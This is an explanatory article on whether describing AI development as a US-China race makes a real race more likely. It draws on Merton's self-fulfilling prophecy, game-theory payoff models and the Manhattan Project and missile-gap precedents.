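# Does Talk of an AI Race Create One? The Self-Fulfilling Race Argument and Safety Advocates' Use of Race Framing

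## What does it mean to say that talk of an AI race creates one?

According to the self-fulfilling race argument, describing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race makes a real race more likely and more dangerous. Researchers have made this argument since 2018, mostly about the United States and China. Some critics add that safety advocates have themselves spread the description and benefited from it. Safety advocates are people and organisations whose stated purpose includes reducing catastrophic risk from AI, including some of the companies that build it.

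The race narrative is the description of AI development as a contest that one side will win and the others lose. People can use this description when no company or government is racing, or not use it when some are.

### A sound bank and a rumour

The idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) started from a maxim of an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." He then illustrated it with a story about an invented bank, which both he and the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) call a "parable".

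In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the queue draws others who want to rescue their own savings. Since no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, the withdrawals ruin it, and by the end of the week the false rumour has come true. The depositors need not be foolish, because once enough other people are withdrawing, it is a mistake to leave money in the bank.

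In Merton's definition, a false belief about a situation leads people to behave in a new way, and the new behaviour makes the belief come true. This can happen only when the predicted event depends on what people do. As Merton remarked, predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. Whoever spread the rumour about the bank can wrongly cite its closure as proof of having been right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error". The AI argument is hard to assess for the same reason, because we would expect to see a fierce race whether the narrative had started it or had simply forecast it correctly.

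A shorter example in the same essay is closer to the AI case. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause it. An auditor could have settled the rumour about the bank by reading its books, but the nations' belief is about each other's intentions, and each side's reaction gives the other new evidence for it.

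Merton also had a way of testing such claims. White trade unionists of the time excluded Black workers from their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Merton thought the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, since it left many Black workers with few jobs except those offered by employers facing strikes. His evidence was that strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit them. A comparable test for AI would need a case in which people dropped the belief in a race, or the policies built on it, and their rivals then behaved differently.

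Merton had little faith in telling people they were mistaken as a remedy. The cure for bank runs was deposit insurance, which took away the reason to run. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash, and 28 a year in the twelve years after the creation of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Other banking laws passed in the same period, so insurance cannot explain all of this large fall.

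The essay has a footnote on the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", a forecast that fails because it changes people's behaviour. A warning about an AI race could in principle work like that if it frightened governments into an agreement.

### Three contests under one word

People use "AI race" to mean a contest between companies, between states trying to reach artificial general intelligence, or between armed forces. They often use evidence about one kind of race in arguments about another.

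Companies compete for customers, investors and researchers. The leading ones also compete to build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A self-fulfilling prophecy isn't needed to explain this competition, although talk of a race might still change how fast the companies go or how much testing they skip.

The contest between states concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, covers this contest, mainly between the United States and China. Its contributors discuss whether the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself, and whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance.

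The AI race differs from other contests in its supposed prize. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The Lowy Institute's *Is the Development of AI Really a 'Race'?* (2026) connects the term with superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) and with the kind of power that nuclear weapons confer. If the first country to reach superintelligence would gain such an advantage, coming second is worth very little, and the image of a finishing line is roughly accurate. The image is misleading if the lead would be temporary or useful only in some fields. *AGI* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019), a set of slides for a talk, asks whether there is room for many winners and whether unassailable leadership is achievable, without answering either question, and adds that "Beliefs matter."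 A government that expects a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to hurry long before anyone can check whether the advantage exists.

Armed forces are adopting AI that falls well short of AGI. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), an article from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine and predicted many arms races among many countries rather than a single race between two.

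Officials tend to speak of a single AI race. In July 2025, for example, the Trump administration released an action plan titled "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) objects that the United States and China are competing in several domains at once, from the most advanced models to computing infrastructure, and are taking different paths to leadership. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

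The choice of term matters too. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, distinguish "AI race" and "AI competition" from "AI arms race" and "AI cold war". The last two terms present the other state as a national security threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures, and "cold war" adds military imagery. A minister who says that the country must win the AI race may mean only that its firms should sell more software, but a minister who says "arms race" is much less likely to mean that.

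### The 2018 paper

The argument in its current form goes back to Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran two research centres at the University of Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They wrote at a time when prominent people and governments were describing AI as a contest between countries. CNAS's *National Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (September 2017) quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be ruler of the world" and Elon Musk's warning that national competition in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. That same year, China had announced a plan to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI and lead the world in it by 2030.

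Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) dated *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* 15 November 2017 and presented it the following February at a new conference on AI, ethics and society in New Orleans. The paper shared the prize for best paper. According to CSER's *Best Paper Award*, the Partnership on AI, an organisation of the leading AI firms, sponsored the prize.

They said the rhetoric also reflected "real shifts in strategy": industry laboratories were fighting over a small pool of talented researchers, and states such as China were announcing ambitious goals. But they argued that the rhetoric brought its own dangers, in addition to those of the competition.

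David Abel, a researcher at Brown University, was in the audience, and his *AAAI 2018 Notes* (Abel, 2018) record how the speakers grouped the dangers. According to the speakers, rhetoric alone hinders the broad debate and consultation that AI needs and "can spark an actual race". If there is also a race, developers cut corners on safety and the risk of real conflict rises. If somebody wins, the winner holds concentrated power, which risks abuse and further conflict.

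Only one item on that list, the risk that race talk starts a race, is a self-fulfilling prophecy. The loss of debate does not depend on a rival's reaction, since officials who believe that delay means defeat have a reason to skip consultation whatever Beijing or Washington is doing. Chatham House (2023) similarly warned that states racing aggressively could sidestep some ethical principles altogether if they thought gaining an advantage was urgent enough. The dangers of a race, and of somebody winning it, are the same whatever started it. So a reader who doubts that words can start a race can still accept most of what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh said.

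The spark is also the entry that most needs explaining, and Abel gave no mechanism for it. The usual explanation comes from game theory. If each side would hold back as long as the other did, the belief that the other is racing can be enough to make both race.

The speakers offered three alternatives to the race: AI for the global good, cooperation on safety-critical systems, and responsible development as a way to earn public trust. Their reasoning was practical, since it matters less who develops AI first if many countries share its power and benefits. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in the 2019 slides, raising for discussion a joint AGI project and a worldwide agreement on sharing the benefits.

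Merton's doubts about education campaigns apply here. A friendlier story about AI, on its own, is like the bank president's assurance that all is well. A benefits agreement is more like deposit insurance, because it would remove part of the reason to race. But depositors trusted the insurance because a government backed it, and there is no comparable authority over the United States and China.

According to Abel's notes, the speakers also thought that talk of AI's power might itself be an information hazard, meaning information that does harm by spreading, and they wanted researchers to promote positive narratives and lobby policymakers for them. This concern is awkward for safety advocates, because when they warn that AI may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, they also tell governments that it may become powerful enough to be worth having first. Much of the later criticism of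 safety advocates starts from this difficulty.

### How the argument spread

Talk of a race was already growing fast. *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, 2018) reported that the phrase "AI arms race" had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018, and that a new article on the subject entered the LexisNexis news database almost every week. Search counts are a crude measure, and although these establish that people were talking about a race, they don't establish whether any government or company acted differently as a result.

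Criticism of the race narrative also grew. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) called the arms race narrative a mistaken view of the risks from AI and a source of significant new risks. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff 2019), a review of 21 sets of ethical guidelines, cited Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh but changed the argument. It says the race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", and adds a few lines later that an AI race has long since established itself. This version keeps the harms but mostly drops the claim that talk created the race.

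*Mainframes*, a study of AI rhetoric from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that perceptions of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect investment in safety and security. A later survey by He and Heeks covered 62 publications, from 2024 or earlier, that used the phrase "AI cold war" about international relations, and traced the phrase to an October 2018 article in *Wired* magazine. Critics in these publications charged that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and undermines cooperation on research and regulation. They also charged it with "self-reinforced militarisation", a military version of the claim that race talk is self-fulfilling.

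The argument is still being made. In June 2026 the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge published a collection of essays against treating AI as a zero-sum competition, with contributors including the strategist Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarized their warning that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

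A survey of the literature can show that many people have made a charge, but not that the charge is correct. Several of these works cite one another or share authors and institutions, and much of their content is warnings about what could happen, so treating them as separate findings would count one idea several times.

### Two claims that often travel together

Critics of the race narrative tend to say both that it is false and that it causes racing, as *Killer Apps* did. Either claim can be true without the other.

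The narrative could be false and have no effect. This would be the case if China had never made AGI a priority, and American companies were building frontier models for the money and would have built them just as fast had nobody mentioned China. The narrative could also be true and have a large effect. If the bank in Merton's story really were shaky, but would survive if depositors were patient, an accurate rumour would still make it fail. Similarly, two governments might already be competing over AI, and an accurate description of their competition might make both go faster.

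Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the starting belief to be false. That is too strict for AI, because nobody in 2017 could check whether a race to AGI was under way, and an unproven belief can also bring about what it describes. Critics who call the race narrative false usually mean that only part of it is. Bryson and Malikova (2021), in *Is There an AI Cold War?*, accepted that the narrative rests in part on genuine security concerns, but disputed its picture of a contest between two powers in which everyone else can only take sides.

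The two claims also require different evidence. We can check whether the narrative was false in a given year by looking at the supposed rival's budgets, plans and the models it was trying to build at the time. To show that the narrative caused racing, we need to find decisions that would have gone differently without it, which is much harder. If China was not racing in 2018, American talk could still have pushed it into a race later. Proof that China is racing now would therefore not vindicate the people who said it was racing in 2018, since they may have helped cause the race.

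## How could a belief in a race cause a race?

Suppose two countries, A and B, are both developing AI carefully, and each is content to continue as long as the other does. Then a report in A claims that B is racing to AGI. A's leaders may speed up even if the report only makes them think this is more likely than they did before. B's leaders notice A's new data centres and shorter safety tests, conclude that A is racing, and speed up too, so the report's claim becomes true even though it was false when published.

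Reports like this come up in arguments about AI policy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that China would gain a huge advantage if the United States stopped alone (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for reaching superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

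### A worked example

Whether a report changes what A does depends on what A stands to gain and lose. A and B are in what game theorists call an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and to race if it doesn't. Say that each country gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

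Let p be the probability that A's leaders assign to B racing. Holding back gives A an average payoff of 4(1 − p) + 0p, which is 4 − 4p. Racing gives it 3(1 − p) + 2p, which is 3 − p. So holding back is better for A only if p is below 1/3.

Before the report, A's leaders put p at 0.2. Holding back is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they hold back. If the report raises p to 0.5, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so they race. B's leaders see this and would get 0 by holding back and 2 by racing, so they race as well. Both countries have acted rationally, but each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4.

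Neither country can get out of the race alone, because the payoff for whichever stops first drops from 2 to 0. Proving the original report false doesn't help either, since A's leaders can now see for themselves that B is racing. The United States kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that it had overestimated the Soviet arsenal, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

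A's leaders might know that the report is false and still race, if they expect B's leaders to think A believed it and to race in response. In the same way, a depositor who knows that a bank is sound may withdraw their money because other depositors are withdrawing theirs.

The payoffs determine how easily this happens. If racing alone were worth 1 instead of 3, A would hold back at any p below 0.6, and the same report would not change A's choice.

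### When talk makes no difference

Many people who say an AI race is unavoidable have a different game in mind, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries get 3 if they both hold back and 1 if they both race, while a country that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If country A thinks country B will race with probability p, holding back is worth 3 − 3p to A and racing is worth 5 − 4p. Racing is worth 2 − p more, which is always at least 1, so A does better by racing whatever it believes about B.

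| A's estimate that B is racing | Assurance game: hold back | Assurance game: race | Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | Prisoner's dilemma: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Both countries would still be better off if both held back. But A would race even if its leaders were certain that B was not racing, so what they hear about B can neither start the race nor stop it. Race talk can therefore be self-fulfilling only if the payoffs are like those of the assurance game.

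The race narrative also includes a claim about how much winning is worth. If A's leaders come to think that racing alone is worth 5 rather than 3, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and they will race however much they trust B. A belief would still have caused the race, but because that belief is about the value of winning, evidence of B's good intentions wouldn't stop them from racing.

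### Which game does AI resemble?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out where the boundary between the two games lies. In their model two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first and receives the larger prize. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control or war. Let x be the chance that a careful country still finishes first against a fast one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

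(0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize) > c

and a coordination game, of the assurance kind, if c is the larger.

For example, suppose the first prize is 10, the second prize is 2 and x is a quarter. Accelerating against a careful rival then gains a country 2, before subtracting the cost c. If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever it believes about the other. If c is 3, each holds back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and the threshold for p happens to be one third again.

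They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided that careful development benefits the countries more in the meantime. So a belief that AGI is close can undermine restraint even if neither country's opinion of the other has changed.

In all of their games, a country wants to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. This follows partly from the assumption that both countries bear all of c as soon as one accelerates, which means that a country that joins a race adds nothing to the danger.

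Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has argued since 2022 that AI is not clearly an arms race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) starts from an ordinary arms race, in which a side loses 1 unit by building weapons and takes the other side's 10 units if it builds alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. A side's expected payoff is now 0 if both hold back, −1 if it builds alone, −6 if both build, and −10 if only the other side builds. This is an assurance game, but a fragile one, because with these numbers a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that the other will build is below 20%.

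With Grace's other numbers held fixed, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45% and an assurance game when it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither side should build, whatever the other does. Grace pointed out that the numbers are made up, and that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower boundary would fall from 45% to about 8%.

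In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a May 2023 article for Time, Grace argued that a side can in theory always win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but that the winner of an AI race may be advanced AI itself. Grace compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that someone else, Bob, might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob.

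Whether racing is the better choice depends on whether it makes disaster more likely when a rival is already racing. Grace's 2022 essay includes a spreadsheet model of this. In one case, unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed, so you would have no chance of finishing first if you put everything into safety. Putting everything into safety is still your best choice, because half of the benefit of your safety work carries over to the rival, who will probably be the one to build AGI. This result would not hold if the rival ignored your safety research, and Grace said that the models "probably aren't very good". But if something like this model is right, learning that a rival is racing gives you no reason to race.

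The self-fulfilling argument therefore applies only when the danger is moderate. If the danger is slight, countries race whatever they expect their rivals to do, and if it is great enough, they should hold back whatever they expect. Leaders may also misjudge the danger. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) describes cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but this doesn't show that racing is in their interest. If they have misjudged what is in the horses, better information could stop them, which it couldn't do in a prisoner's dilemma.

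Roussel and colleagues tried to locate the middle range. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make development safe. The result depends heavily on C, the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely. If C is low enough, both states race, which they call Preemption. If C is high enough, both pause (Safe Harmony). If C is in between, each state pauses only if it expects the other to (Trust). When one state is well ahead, the leader can also pause while the laggard races to overtake it (Subversion).

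When two evenly matched states expect the winner to take everything and are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the formulas give Trust for values of C between about 1.6 and 8.9. Only in this range could a report about the rival change what a state ought to do. If uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible doubles, the range falls to between about 0.8 and 2.2, so confident forecasts of superintelligence also make racing more attractive.

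The model's assumptions somewhat favor a moratorium. In its equations, a state that pauses can still win, with no risk of catastrophe, which makes "pausing" closer to perfectly safe development than to a lasting ban. The seven authors also argued that states increasingly fear losing control, but the government actions they cite, such as the British AI safety summit and the new safety institutes, date from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration's plan for winning the race. Two of the seven have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which wants the ban.

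Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly called the contest a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. Root (2026) also found, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that adding existential and systemic risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

The models mostly agree that the answer depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe is, compared with the prize. But none of them shows what payoffs American and Chinese leaders actually have in mind. A government that hardly worries about catastrophe is in a prisoner's dilemma, so race talk won't change its choice. If safety advocates persuade it that the danger is serious, it may hold back, but a false report that its rival is racing could then start a race.

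### What rivals can see of each other

In an assurance game, the obvious remedy is for each side to show the other that it is holding back. The security dilemma, an idea that John Herz named in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed in a 1978 article, makes this difficult. When one state takes steps to protect itself, another feels less safe and responds in kind. Abraham and colleagues explain that this is especially likely when neither side can tell the other's offensive capabilities from its defensive ones.

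This problem seems bad in the case of AI, because a large data centre looks much the same from outside whether its operators want to defend their country's networks, attack someone else's or sell chatbots. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI strategy, notes that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. In the worked example, country A speeds up out of fear and would still prefer that both countries hold back, but B's leaders can see only that A has sped up. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise ways of verifying what the other country is doing so much.

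But more information can also make things worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches this surprising result with a model that much of the later work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

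A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards the winner. At e = 1, they consider the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. If it knows only its own capability, it cuts safety only when that capability is low, and a team with low capability is less likely to win.

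But if enmity between the teams is low and cutting corners matters much more than skill, it can be safer for the teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. It is always safest if no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Adding teams usually raises the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their model includes some luck, so a lead only improves a state's chances. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety. In the model, knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous than not knowing it only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

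They illustrate this with Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but the United States launched its own satellite within four months of the very public Soviet success. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no such response. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, though, so the cases don't test it.

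Accurate news that a rival is just behind can therefore make a race more dangerous. Hostile language might too, if it raises enmity. In the two-team example with full information, the risk rises from 23% when enmity (e) is 0.5 to 42% when it is 1. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are competing from the start, so the model can explain how talk makes a race worse, not how talk starts one.

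### Inside one country

So far A has been a single player with a single estimate of p. But a real country contains officials who want budgets, founders who want investors, and companies that want fewer rules. A belief in a race can help all of them before anyone in B reacts.

The simplest way a belief in a race could cause one is by attracting public money. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued that an us-versus-them framing mobilises government support and also gives China a reason to join the race. According to Werner, leading AI companies and their investors had shifted over the previous two years from talking about benefits for all of humanity to describing a zero-sum game.

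Private investors who expect the winner to take nearly everything put their money into whichever company looks fastest, because a stake in the company that comes second would be worth little. In the *Time* article, Grace wrote that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but can matter a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune. Grace added that talk of an arms race strengthens the idea that they need to pursue those interests.

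Recruitment works in a similar way. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described a small pool of researchers, and each one a company hires is unavailable to its competitors. Managers can also invoke a race to push their existing staff to work harder. Google co-founder Sergey Brin pressed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

Finally, complying with rules on safety testing takes time, and the rules are easier to argue against if a rival might use that time to get ahead. Companies have made this case in advertisements, white papers and testimony to Congress, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

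These channels mean that talk can matter even in a prisoner's dilemma. A president who wants to race at every value of p may still need the legislature to fund it, and a frightening report about the rival may get the money approved. The country can then race faster, even though the report didn't change whether it wanted to race. The channels also make a race harder to stop, because the people hired with the money will want it to continue. These sources don't show how strong the channels are. They describe what companies said and had to gain, but don't measure how much less money or how many more rules there would have been without the talk.

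### Would there be a race anyway?

The main objection to this argument is that profit and rivalry would make AI companies race even if nobody had ever used the word. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year to the world economy.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, studied a model in which such incentives are enough to produce a race. Teams either follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down, or ignore them. The first to finish gets a large prize, but a team that ignored precautions may lose all its gains in a disaster. Strategies that earn more become more common, without any team hearing reports about its rivals or forming a view of their intentions.

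Suppose a team can go one and a half times as fast by ignoring safety, and the prize is fairly easy to reach. If the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, the teams would be better off if all of them were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. Cimpeanu and colleagues treat the "racing narrative" as a product of the incentives, the reverse of what the self-fulfilling argument claims. They also found much less carelessness when a few teams had many more connections than the rest, so a race was not certain even under these conditions.

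A model like this shows that profit could produce a race without any narrative, but not that it did. The model is also more convincing about companies than about governments, which don't collect the profits and have more options for dealing with a rival. Both explanations may be partly right, if companies raced for the money and talk of China kept governments from slowing them down.

To tell whether fear of China or profit drives American decisions about AI, we would need a surprise about China that leaves profits unchanged. Suppose American officials learned from a reliable source that China had no serious programme to build AGI, while customers kept paying as much for AI as before. If fear had been driving the decisions, budgets should shrink or stalled safety rules should start to advance, but little should change if the motive had been profit. Conversely, if demand for AI collapsed and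 spending continued because officials still feared China, profit would be a poor explanation.

Even then the result could mislead. The news might lower p without taking it below the threshold, or it might arrive after both countries had started to race, when correcting the mistake no longer helps. It is therefore best to look early, before the rival has had a chance to respond. Minutes and private letters from the time of the decision are better evidence than speeches, because a company seeking a subsidy or lighter regulation has good reason to mention China in public whether or not China affects its plans.

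## Have mistaken beliefs about a rival started races before?

Government records from earlier arms races are now partly open, so we can compare what one side believed about its rival with what the rival was doing. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) makes this comparison for the American project to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and for the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Belfield wrote it as a warning to people who work on AI risk. He relied mainly on two books, and some of his dates and figures differ from those in other sources.

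A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing may end up racing alone, in a mistaken race. If the rival starts racing in response, the mistaken belief becomes self-fulfilling. Only a self-fulfilling race would be a precedent for the claim that talk of an AI race creates one, although a mistaken race can do a lot of harm by itself.

### The race against Germany

In August 1939 the physicists Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. They and other scientists feared that Germany might be building a bomb and wanted the United States to speed up its own research. Little happened for two years. Belfield dates Roosevelt's approval of an atomic programme to October 1941. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* dates his tentative approval of a bomb to January 1942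 and his final approval to that December.

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the first estimate. In its peak year, it took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of US GDP. The Congressional Research Service gives that year as 1946, after the war, but *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) gives it as 1944. The earlier date fits better because the two percentages imply that federal spending was about 40% of GDP, a wartime level.

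Germany, by contrast, decided against an atomic programme. Belfield writes that Hitler made this decision in June 1942. His armaments chief and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that the Germans also thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed. Germany therefore underestimated its rival, the opposite of the Allies' mistake.

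American fears peaked that summer. On 22 June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans did, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but notes that it also helped Compton argue for more work on the American bomb.

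Better information about the German programme came slowly and had little effect on the American one. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that the Americans could not accept this as final while definite possibilities of a German bomb remained. In November 1944 an Allied scientific mission in Europe reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos as a result. According to an account that Belfield quotes, Rotblat kept quiet about his reasons under threat of deportation.

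Groves's caution makes sense if we change one number in the earlier assurance game, where racing was the better choice if p, the chance that the rival is racing, was above 1/3. Suppose losing to Hitler counts as −100 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4 − 104p and racing is worth 3 − p, so the country should race unless p is below about 1%. Reports that nobody could find a German bomb project were unlikely to push p that low. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who thinks a rival's victory in AI would be a catastrophe.

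This was a mistaken race, but not a self-fulfilling one, because Germany never joined it. The Germans had little chance to react, since the project was secret mainly to keep them from finding out about it, as Wellerstein (2013) explains in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* The false belief about Germany did contribute to a real race with the Soviet Union, which had no serious programme during the war but tested its first bomb in August 1949, with a great deal of help from spies.

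Belfield suggests that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, noting that the other major powers all judged a wartime effort too expensive and that the United States took two years to persuade. This is decent evidence that fear of Germany mattered, but the ten-year figure is a guess.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In November the Gaither Report, a secret review for President Eisenhower, warned of a missile gap. Daniel Ellsberg, who first worked at RAND in the summer of 1958, remembered the Air Force and the CIA forecasting several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. The fear was that the Soviets could destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack and leave the United States unable to retaliate.

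In Belfield's account, an intelligence estimate of 7 June 1961 exposed the mistake by showing that the Soviets had four ICBMs and the United States about forty. But the declassified estimate of that date, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives a range of 50–100 Soviet launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating at least 120, while the Army and Navy thought there were no more than a few. The revised estimate that September, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the range to 10–25 and included the possibility that the Soviets could fire from only a few launchers. The figure of four comes from Ellsberg's memoir, and a review in The New York Review of Books says Ellsberg learned of it in September.

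Even with 25 launchers, the Soviet Union would have been behind the United States, so there was still no missile gap. But the documents show that the evidence had allowed a more accurate estimate for some time. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), in 1960 the Army and Navy had forecast 50 Soviet missiles for mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, gave the highest figure each time. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also encouraged the mistake by boasting of turning out missiles "like sausages".

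It is harder to say how much of the American build-up came from the false belief. The supposed gap was useful to politicians, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend before the 1960 election. But the build-up continued after the belief was corrected. In a private conversation in December 1962, reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it". McNamara gave uncertainty as the reason, not a Soviet lead. According to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), the United States had 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers and 656 launchers on submarines by September 1967.

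The Soviet Union eventually joined this race. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), the text of a 1968 CBS report, says that the Soviets had more than doubled their ICBMs in a year, to over 700. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* adds that American estimates in the 1960s had understated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. If the American build-up prompted the Soviet one, the missile gap was partly self-fulfilling, but only partly, because the huge Soviet lead originally predicted for about 1961 never came about.

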